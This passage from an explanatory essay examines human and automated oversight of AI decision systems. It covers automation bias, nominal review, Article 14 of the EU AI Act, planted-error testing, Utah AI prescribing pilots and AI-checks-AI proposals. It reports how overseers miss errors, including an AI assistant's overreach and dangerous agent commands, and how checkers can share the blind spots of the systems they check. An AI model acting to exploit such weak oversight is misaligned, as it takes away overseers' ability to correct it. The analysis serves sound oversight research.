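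Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination also tended to do worse than the better of the two when the AI outperformed the person, and to do better than both otherwise. AI may still have helped the people in these studies, since a team can fall short of the software and still beat the person working alone. But the findings suggest that a reviewer will often make a decision worse if the software is better at it than she is.

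"Unable" still overstates what the research shows. In Yan's experiment, ordinary people with no special training blocked about 60 per cent of an AI assistant's overreach when they decided on every action. Performance varies greatly with how common errors are and how clearly the reviewer can see them. A policy that ignores these conditions will probably fail, as Green says, but a policy could specify them.

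His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it depends on what governments would have done if no human had been involved. A 2016 Wisconsin case gives it some support. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, even though the supplier kept its method secret. One of the court's reasons was that judges remained free to disregard the score, but nobody had to show that they could tell when it was wrong.

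### Adding a person to fix a machine

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe how lawmakers come to require a human reviewer. Someone points out that an algorithm is bad at something people are supposed to be good at, such as handling unusual cases, so lawmakers add a person to the process. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

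The strengths of human reviewers and algorithms do not necessarily add up when the two are combined. A person who handles unusual cases well when working alone may handle them badly when they come after two hundred routine ones, with a recommendation already on the screen. The EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that a combined system can have "the worst of both worlds", with people slowing down the software while its speed keeps them from making informed decisions.

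The EDPS uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of this problem. Boeing installed software that could adjust the aircraft's stabiliser automatically, and assumed pilots would handle anything unusual. When the software wrongly pushed the nose down, the pilots had too little information and training to override it in time, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to state what the person is there to do, and then regulate the whole system so that a person could actually do it. Their models are railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators already deal with the equipment, staff and organisation together. They cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. Unlike Green, they are not generally suspicious of human oversight. They take no side on whether a person or an algorithm should make a given decision, and say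 they generally cannot agree on it themselves.

### Do overseers correct biased advice?

In the European Commission's experiments with 1,400 professionals, which the EDPS describes, participants were no more likely to reject unfair recommendations than fair ones. Yet bias is one of the defects that lawmakers most often expect a person to fix. If this result is typical, the fairness of decisions depends heavily on which software the employer buys, and the overseer does little to make up for a bad choice.

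The experiments alone cannot show whether the professionals failed to notice the bias or noticed it and went along with it. But employees tended to put their company's interests first even when nobody had told them to, and training people to recognise bias would not change that. Their managers would have to make clear that fairness is part of the job, and accept it when an employee puts fairness ahead of the company's interests.

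A fair-minded reviewer might also miss bias, because a single recommendation seldom looks unfair. If the software refuses a woman with a modest income and a short credit history, the loan officer may reasonably agree. The bias appears only when somebody compares hundreds of such women with similar men and finds that the software approved more of the men. An officer who sees one file at a time cannot make that comparison, though the bank's credit committee could make it from its monthly totals.

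### Why organisations keep nominal review

Researchers have offered several explanations for why organisations keep paying for human reviewers even when those reviewers catch few errors. Each explanation fits some documented cases better than others.

#### Cost and legal protection

Real review is expensive, so Wells Fargo's senior management stopped one manager's attempt to have every affidavit read. Management also discouraged real review in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2016 and 2019, software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported, and the government sent debt notices when the figures differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because management set targets for the number of notices, according to the EDPS.

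These reviews were so thin because that saved money, but having no reviewer would have saved even more. Wells Fargo kept reviewers because a court would not accept an unsigned affidavit.

A human reviewer can also protect a company from legal duties. When drivers in Britain and Portugal challenged Uber's decision to shut them out of its app for alleged fraud, Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because its employees had examined the cases. A Dutch district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023, concluding that the employees' part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. The protection may now be weakening, since *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a fine of €825 million on Uber to Article 22.

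Lawmakers can accidentally encourage vague claims of human involvement. A draft EU law to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI left out systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues point out that this gave companies a reason to say they had a human in the loop without being more specific. The EU later withdrew the proposal.

#### Someone to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

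In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers paid attention, as the EDPS reports. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

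The way the criminal law divided the blame fits Elish's account well. But the driver was not powerless, because she could have watched the road. There is also no evidence that Uber employed safety drivers to have somebody to blame. Elish's idea of the crumple zone explains who suffers after a failure better than why companies keep reviewers.

Reviewers do not always take the blame. In the trading and banking cases, regulators mostly fined the firms. When FinCEN penalised an individual at U.S. Bank, it chose the former chief operational risk officer, not one of the investigators who worked under the caps.

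#### Ritual and habit

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing often works as a ritual. Auditors seldom have time to examine an organisation's work, so they check whether it has a system for controlling that work. The organisation learns to produce what auditors can check, such as written procedures and signatures. The audit then reassures people without establishing whether the work is any good.

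Knight Capital's review of its trading controls looks much like what Power describes, since some employees thought they only had to confirm that a control existed. The chief executive's certification did not mention the risk that one faulty server could ruin the firm. Power's account suggests the same might happen under Article 14 if auditors check for a stop button and a training certificate but never watch anyone use the button or apply the training.

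The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept danger without noticing, using the case of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and saw the next shuttle return safely, so what had once been alarming became normal. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

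Citigroup's warning pop-up is a good match for the NASA case if people on the desk had grown used to seeing it, as one trader's account suggests. One difference is that NASA's engineers investigated the damage each time, while the trader who got the warning didn't scroll down.

Staff at U.S. Bank knew that the alert caps were hiding suspicious activity and concealed the reason for the caps from the regulator, so neither ritual nor habit explains what happened there. An outsider who asks naive questions may be enough to break a habit, but a bank that is hiding something will have its answers ready. In that case, a regulator needs the power to inspect the bank's records and the expertise to understand them.

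### What a reviewer can do besides catch errors

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green judges reviewers by too narrow a standard. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might play, and only the first is to correct the system. Others include preserving human jobs and helping people deal with the software. The table shows how six of the roles apply to a loan officer, with a suggested way for a bank to check whether she fulfils each one.

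| Role | What the loan officer does | Evidence that she does it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Finds and reverses wrong recommendations | The share of known errors she catches |
| Resilience | Keeps lending going when the software fails | A practice day with the software switched off |
| Justification | Gives the applicant reasons | The reasons match the facts in the file |
| Dignity | Listens to the applicant | The applicant spoke to her while she could still change the result |
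| Accountability | Answers for the decision | She had the time and authority to decide otherwise |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Nobody can complete a large loan in seconds |

Reviewers may do the most good by hearing appeals, which combines several of these roles. If 150 of the bank's 200 daily errors are wrongful refusals, and one in ten of those applicants appeals, the officers will hear 15 such appeals a day. If they catch three-quarters of these errors, they will correct about 11 a day, nearly twice the 6 they would catch by examining 400 applications at random. They could do this even if another 200 people appealed without good reason. They would probably catch more than three-quarters, because applicants can supply facts that the software lacked.

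Appeals don't catch every wrong decision. In this example, 135 people a day have a good case but never appeal, and nobody appeals against a loan that the bank should have refused. People also need some way of knowing that the decision was wrong. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Students protested, and within days the government abandoned the algorithm's grades. The students could see that something was wrong because they could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, whereas a rejected borrower usually has nothing to compare the decision with.

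The argument from dignity is that people deserve to have another person consider their case, even if the outcome stays the same. Many people would agree, but the argument doesn't support nominal review. If an officer approves a file in a few seconds without reading it, nobody has considered the applicant's case, and a bank that claims otherwise has misled her. Accountability also depends on real control. A named officer can fairly answer for a refusal if she had time to read the file, but otherwise she is close to being Elish's crumple zone, blamed for a decision she had little control over.

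Another reply is that the AI Act's drafters knew about these problems, since Article 14 names automation bias. The article also treats oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy, data quality and risk management. As written, the Act therefore doesn't let a supplier excuse a defective system by adding a human reviewer, which answers part of Green's complaint.

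But being aware of automation bias does not prevent it. In the 1999 flight simulation experiment, the students knew their gauges were always right, yet they followed the computer's wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. An organisation could appear to satisfy this part of Article 14 by giving every overseer a lecture on automation bias, without any of them catching more errors.

### Testing reviewers instead of counting them

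Langer and colleagues describe two ways of checking whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor can work through a checklist, asking for example whether the overseers have had training and whether there is a stop button. This takes few resources, but an organisation can pass even if its overseers are ineffective. Alternatively, researchers can have the overseers monitor the system for a set period, and measure whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when they should and override the decisions they should. Researchers could also compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining a recommendation, and keep the one that works best.

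The second approach measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it has several difficulties. One is that a test needs many errors to give a precise answer. Suppose the bank seeds one error a day among each officer's 40 cases, and after 20 working days an officer has caught 15 of the 20, or 75 per cent. Her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 53 to 89 per cent. At the same catch rate, 200 seeded errors would narrow the range to about 69 to 80 per cent, but that would take most of a working year, and the supplier might update the software in that time.

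The bank could get an answer sooner by seeding ten errors a day, but people notice common errors much more easily than rare ones, so the test would make the officer look better than she is. It could instead pool the results of all ten officers, which would give it 200 errors within a month. That would show how well the team performs but little about any one officer. This may be enough for a regulator, who mainly needs to know whether the bank's oversight works.

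A fair test also has to count the correct recommendations that an officer overrides. Otherwise, an officer who rejects every recommendation would get the best score.

Some errors can't be checked against an agreed answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A lender might try to approve the same share of men and women, or to have equal default rates among the men and women it approves. If the two groups' finances differ, it usually cannot do both. The lender would have to choose a definition before testing whether its loan officers catch unfair recommendations, and critics could reasonably dispute that choice.

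Results may also not carry over from one setting to another. Someone monitoring a self-driving car needs to stay alert for hours, while someone overseeing hiring decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. Good tests require people who know how to run experiments, and a small company is unlikely to employ any. Langer and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which an auditor starts with a checklist and calls for an experiment if the results are unclear. This would save money, but nominal review tends to produce very clear paperwork, so the organisations that most need a test might be the least likely to face one. Testing some randomly chosen organisations would reduce that risk.

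Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an auditor lets the organisation justify it afterwards. Standards bodies are still working on the details. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the postponed dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. If the standards are late again, banks will have to provide effective oversight from December 2027 without an agreed way of showing that it is effective.

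## What keeps oversight working as automation grows?

A bank may have to provide effective oversight before anyone has agreed how to measure it. It can borrow methods from breast clinics, airports and other banks. Each method improves something different, so the bank first has to know where its oversight is weak.

| Method | What it improves | Its cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Send reviewers the riskiest cases | The share of errors that reach a reviewer | Errors that look low-risk get less attention |
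| Loosen review in stages | The time reviewers have for other work | Coverage falls |
| Plant known errors | What the bank knows about its detection rate, and perhaps the rate itself | It covers only errors somebody thought of |
| Require unaided practice and retesting | Skill | It takes time away from review |
| Limit growth to review capacity | Coverage, by keeping it from falling | Reviewers get no better at spotting errors |

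None of these automatically shows reviewers where a new version of the software goes wrong. Planted errors can, if the bank takes them from the new version's mistakes.

### A second reader only where it helps

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which software decided which scans needed two readers.

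Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to two mammography screening groups, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, an AI model scored each scan from 1 to 10, and only scans that scored 10 went to a second radiologist. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University.

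About 90 per cent of the scans in the AI group had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. With two readers for the rest, the average was 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a cut of 45 per cent. The interim results showed a cut of 44 per cent.

The table combines the detection figures in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* with the final results that Epocrates and HealthDay (2026) summarised.

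| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row follows from the first two, since 6.4 out of 7.95 is 80.5 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings fell only slightly, and the fall could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been slow-growing ones that a later screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists can do just over half the reading without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that the women in the AI group will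 live longer.

In the trial, the researchers changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so they could not separate the two effects. A radiologist still read every scan. A bank that leaves its low-risk applications unread reduces human review further than the Swedish clinics did, and it would need to test applications below its risk threshold to find out what it was missing.

Selecting cases by score also makes coverage depend on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the trial with a newer one. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Among cancers that appeared between screenings, both versions gave it to only about 45 per cent. The update is an improvement,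 but a clinic that installs it changes which women get a second reader, even if its selection rule stays the same.

Reviewers seem to prefer selective checking. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by an AI system, less than 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI graded badly, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops explored what reviewers want from their software, so they provide little evidence about which approach catches more errors.

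### What a clean record proves

Since October 2026, software from Nolla Health, a New York company, has been prescribing acne treatments in Utah. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the software picks one of eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the checks loosen as the software treats more patients. For the first 100 patients, a physician is in the loop, reviewing every prescription before the pharmacy receives it. After that, the physician is on the loop, and the software issues prescriptions by itself. The physician reviews these prescriptions weekly up to the 500th patient, and then must spot-check at least 10 per cent of them each month.

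Suppose reviewers find no errors in the first 100 cases. The software could still have an error rate of 3 per cent, because a system that bad would produce 100 clean cases in a row about one time in twenty. In general, if $p$ is the true error rate, $d$ the reviewers' detection rate and $n$ the number of cases, the chance that reviewers find nothing is

$$(1 - p\,d)^n$$

Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, which is roughly $3/(n\,d)$.

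| Detection rate | Highest plausible error rate after 100 clean cases | After 500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 13.6%, as among the 1,053 testers of Claude Code | 22% | 4.4% |

A clean record from inattentive reviewers therefore proves very little, and nobody can interpret the record without knowing the detection rate.

According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Utah allows Nolla to move to the next stage if the reviewing physicians agree with at least 95 per cent of the software's prescriptions and the software misses no "hard stops", the cases it must pass to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug. If physicians disagree with five prescriptions out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10 per cent.

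The strength of the rule on hard stops depends on how many patients should trigger one. If only five of the first 100 should and the software catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45 per cent of such patients in the long run. Planted cases would help, because Utah could test the software on hundreds of invented patients who should not get the drug. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The value of that testing depends on how many errors there were and how closely the cases resembled real patients.

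#### When the doctors disagree

An older pilot in Utah shows that agreement is hard to measure. Software from Doctronic has been assessing requests to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9 per cent the physician wanted more information, but a second physician who reviewed these cases usually disagreed with the first. At least one physician supported the renewal in 97 per cent of cases.

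Doctronic's record is therefore 91 or 97 per cent, depending on how the state counts. For another pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 per cent agreement over 250 cases and then more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000. If physicians disagree with each other more often than these thresholds allow, even excellent software would fail, and a company would be tempted to look for lenient reviewers. Doctronic's figures come from its own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. Nolla's arrangement is better because a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews.

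#### Objections to loosening

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to Doctronic's pilot, which it had learned about only after the state signed the agreement. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the board asked for the programme to be suspended, because a prescription renewal is also a chance to check for side effects and adjust the dose. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. This was true, but it did not answer the objection to the later stages, when physicians will no longer review every recommendation. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) similarly warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

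Oversight has not loosened automatically from one stage to the next. Doctronic was still in the first stage after seven months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months. But a clinician had to authorise every request during that period, so the record provides little evidence of how safe the software would be alone.

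Monthly spot checks are a weak way to notice that software has got worse. Suppose Nolla's software writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, a physician checks 100 of them, and an update raises the error rate from 0.5 to 2 per cent. Even if she recognises every error in her sample, she has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none in the month after the update. If she does see one, it may not alarm her, because she would also have seen at least one in about 39 per cent of the months before the update.

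TechTarget also cites a warning by the Stanford professor Michelle Mello about "scope creep", in which a supplier significantly changes a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The record from the first 500 patients covers only the version that treated them. A sensible rule would return the software to an earlier stage after a major update. A short return might be enough for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling.

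### Planting errors among real cases

Airports have long used planted errors to measure the people who screen baggage. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message confirming that the item was not real if she reported it, or showing what she missed if she let the bag through. This lets managers calculate each screener's detection rate from ordinary shifts, while giving screeners practice at recognising things they might otherwise never see.

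The planted pictures may also help screeners catch real threats, because screeners then see threats more often. In an experiment published in 2005 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A short test with frequent planted errors would therefore overstate how well a bank's officers usually catch errors. But if the bank keeps planting them all year, the higher error rate becomes the usual one, provided the officers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

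The method tests only whether reviewers catch the errors somebody thought to plant. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Test images on an X-ray screen could not have revealed that weakness. A bank likewise needs to test every step from a wrong recommendation to a corrected decision, including whether an officer who spots an error can get the loan stopped.

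Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in the output of AI agents, and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training. They also list warning signs that a bank could track without planting errors. Reviewers may be losing concentration if they spend less and less time on each case but approve as many as before, or if they stop asking for further information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect but ambiguous, since reviewers also speed up as they gain experience. Planted errors can help show which explanation is right.

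Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. An officer who knows that her manager tracks reading time can leave each file open longer. She will also have little reason to cooperate if her pay depends on the results.

### Practice and retesting

Planted errors can show that reviewers have lost skill, but they may not restore it. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI, and to alternate between doing the same task with and without it.

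In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although they seldom did so at work. Many had more trouble working out what to do next, recognising a failed instrument and keeping track of their position without a map display. This is a reason for loan officers to practise making whole decisions on difficult applications, because routine steps may survive long periods without practice.

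Practice reduces the time available for review. If the bank's officers spent one day in twenty on applications without a recommendation, and none of that time counted as review, the bank would lose 5 per cent of its review capacity. It would still catch as many errors as before if practice raised the officers' detection rate from 75 to 79 per cent, or if it prevented a fall from 75 to 71. The actual loss would be smaller, because the bank can also use the unaided assessments to check the software, comparing them with what it would have recommended, knowing that the recommendation did not influence the officer.

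Some occupations require retesting. Under EU rules, people who operate X-ray machines at airports must requalify at least every three years by passing an image test and an assessment of their performance at work. It is hard to say how much requalification itself contributes, since the same screeners also train regularly and see planted threats on their shifts. Its clearest advantage is that screeners who fail must stop screening until they pass, whereas a bank that doesn't test its officers can keep using one whose skills have faded.

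### Growing no faster than the reviewers

All the methods so far are meant to get more out of the available reviewers, but a regulator can also limit how much work reaches them. In 2021 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, restricted the online bank N26 to 50,000 new customers a month because of weaknesses in its controls against money laundering. BaFin lifted the limit in June 2024, after the bank spent heavily on compliance.

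The limit on N26's growth did not solve the problem quickly. In 2024 BaFin fined the bank €9.2 million for late filing of suspicious activity reports in 2022, when the limit was already in force. Slower growth gives a bank time to hire and train people, but it does not clear the alerts already waiting or improve the detection rate.

A fixed monthly number is also a crude limit. The earlier bank's ten reviewers can examine 600 alerts a day and currently receive 500. If every 1,000 new customers generate two more alerts a day, the team has room for 50,000 new customers, which a limit of N26's size would let the bank add in a month. A limit tied to the backlog would adjust automatically. For example, the bank might have to stop accepting customers whenever its oldest unexamined alert was more than ten days old. Under such a rule, Block could not have built up a backlog of 169,000 alerts while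 Cash App kept growing.

Firms have little reason to adopt such a rule voluntarily while their competitors keep growing, which is why it took a regulator to slow N26. The rule is easier to adopt within a firm, where a software team can let its AI agents start new work only after someone has reviewed their last batch. Managers have to accept that the agents will then spend much of their time waiting.

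### Should people stop approving single actions?

Some people who have looked at the same evidence would give up human approval of individual actions altogether. Emre Kazim, who co-heads a company that sells AI governance software, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that nobody can supervise each decision when systems make millions of them. He would have independent AI systems monitor the ones making decisions. People would set the limits, handle the cases that the monitors pass on and answer for failures.

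Kazim has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but good evidence supports part of it. In Anthropic's study an automated check stopped many more dangerous commands than the human testers did, and hard blocks stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken order after the trader had approved it. A program could recognise these errors from a command's text or an order's size. Kazim would have to show that automated checks also catch decisions that look normal but are wrong for the person concerned, without blocking too many good ones.

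#### Does the checker make the same mistakes?

Anyone relying on an automated checker would also have to show that it does not share the errors of the system it checks. Suppose a bank's lending software makes 200 wrong decisions a day, and an automated checker catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 20. If the bank adds a second checker that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, only 2 will get past both. But if both checkers rely on the same model, or learned from the same data, they may miss the same errors. If neither checker can detect half of the 20, 11 will get through. The second checker's overall score of 90 per cent would not reveal this, so the bank has to test it on the errors that the first one missed.

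To find those errors, people have to examine a random sample of the decisions the checkers passed. By the rule for clean records, 3,000 cases without an error would show the true error rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. If the bank's ten officers catch only three-quarters of errors, they would need 4,000 cases, which would take them ten working days. The sample would also need planted errors, because people who find nothing for days become less alert.

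This calculation supports Kazim's argument, because the size of the sample does not depend on how many decisions the software makes. A sample of 4,000 cases would be enough whether a bank received 10,000 applications a day or a million. But more people are harmed as the number of decisions grows. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the larger bank would still make 1,000 wrong decisions a day, and the people affected would need appeals or some other way to get them corrected.

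Automated decisions can also pass every individual check and still be unfair overall. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), written by three employees of the Spanish bank Santander, proves this with a simple example. Suppose two applicants are equally creditworthy and the software rates both at 65, with 60 needed for approval. As a precaution, it subtracts 2 points from the applicant with a long credit history and 10 from the one with a short history, because her score is less certain. It then approves the applicant with the long history at 63 and refuses the other at 55. A check that applicants with the same final score get the same decision will find nothing wrong, yet the software refuses more people with short histories than equally creditworthy people with long ones.

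One proposal is software that compares the overall pattern of a bank's decisions with the pattern the bank expected. It can work only if every important action passes through the bank's controls, the bank can measure the outcome it cares about, and somebody can step in before serious harm occurs. Parts of the idea have been tried in simulations but not yet in a working bank.

The first condition is hard to meet when agents from different organisations interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that failures can then arise where no single organisation's controls can reach.

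#### Redesigning the work around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for anything that requires no judgement, so their position is closer to Kazim's than the papers' titles suggest. They disagree with him about checks that do require judgement. They want developers to design agents whose actions a person can follow and judge, and to consider this as important as what the agents can achieve.

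A reviewer might record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence her. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, since related actions are easier to judge side by side. The reviewer should not benefit when the work is approved, and her employer should not set output targets that penalize careful reading.

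Advocates of human oversight argue that clearer explanations would not be enough, because people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one. They also argue that nobody has yet shown that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary.

Their proposals draw on extensive research, but some are new, and they have not tested the whole package on people who supervise agents. They need to show that the package raises the detection rate for rare errors and keeps it high for months. Yan's experiment gives reason for doubt, because people who received fewer prompts did not examine each one more closely. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

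The method also takes more time. The bank's officers have 12 minutes for each of their 40 daily cases. If writing down their own view first raised this to 16 minutes, they could examine only 30 cases each. With randomly chosen cases, they would have to detect 100 per cent of the errors in those cases, up from 75 per cent, to catch as many as before. The method therefore makes most sense for a few important decisions, such as large mortgages, where the bank wants each one to be right.

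#### Leaving the system out

Others would refuse to deploy a system that people cannot oversee. Ben Green would require government agencies to prove that their oversight works before they use an algorithm. Gaube and colleagues are less definite, but they accept that people may sometimes be unable to provide oversight, and they warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

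Anyone who would refuse automated systems that people cannot oversee has to compare each system with the alternative. Without AI, staff at the Swedish clinics would have done nearly twice as much reading and found fewer cancers at screening. They also have to define "cannot oversee". No person can check a trading algorithm's orders one by one, but exchanges and brokers can control it with hard blocks and trading halts. The case for refusal is strongest when no such limit would catch the error, the harm is permanent and the people affected cannot tell that something went wrong.

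The bank's officers need ten working days to establish that fewer than one in 1,000 of the decisions that pass its automated checks are wrong. If the supplier changes the software every week, they will never finish checking one version before the next arrives. The bank could ask for less frequent updates. If the supplier refuses, the bank will never have that evidence for the version it is running, which is a good reason to keep the software away from decisions the bank cannot later correct.
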